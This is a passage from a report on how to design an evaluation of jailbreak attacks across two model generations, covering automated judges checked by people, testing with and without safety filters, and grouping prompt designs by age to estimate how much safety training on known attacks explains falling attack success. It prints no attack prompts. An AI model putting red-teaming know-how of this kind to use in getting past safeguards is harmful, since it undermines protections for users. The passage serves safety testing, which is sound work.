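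One judge should label all the replies, and people should check its labels on samples from both generations and from every combination of components. Agreement between two automated judges isn't enough, because they could share the same errors, even when they agree as often as Adversa's two judges did (97.9% of replies). Counting refusals would be worse, because newer models often decline without the usual phrases. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, GPT-6 Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of direct requests, and the attack success rate was 2.7%. A keyword search for refusals would have counted most of the other replies as compliance.

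The researchers should also run every test without filters, to see what the training achieved, and with them, to see what users would encounter. Developers can do this for their own models, as Anthropic did with safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6. Outsiders usually can't unless the developer gives them special access or the model has downloadable weights.

Coverage is the hardest cause to isolate, and doing so requires three sets of prompt designs: some that predate both models' training, some from between the two training periods, and some that are new and unpublished.

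| Age of the design | If only coverage changed | If only capability and instruction following changed |
|---|---|---|
| Older than both models | Low in both | Higher in the newer model |
| Between the two | High in the older model, low in the newer one | Higher in the newer model |
| Newer than both | Similar in both | Higher in the newer model |

Comparing the designs from between the two models with the new ones gives an estimate of the effect of coverage. Suppose the rate falls from 50% to 5% for the in-between designs but rises from 40% to 55% for the new ones. The rise suggests that everything except coverage added 15 points. The rate for the in-between designs fell by 45 points despite that, so coverage would account for a drop of about 60 points.

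This estimate assumes that the two groups of designs place similar demands on the model and that nobody tuned either group to one of the generations. It also assumes that the developer learned of each design when it was published, although developers employ people to find such designs earlier. Pairing the harmful instructions with equally strict harmless ones, as suggested earlier for system messages, would help separate instruction following from other factors. If the newer model obeys both kinds more often, it has probably become more obedient in general. If it obeys only the harmless ones more often, its safety training has probably improved as well.

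A test with 300 requests, eight combinations, five wordings, two models, two filter settings and three ages of design would need 144,000 replies. Adversa's survey collected about 25,000, so the test would be expensive, but a developer or a government institute could afford it.
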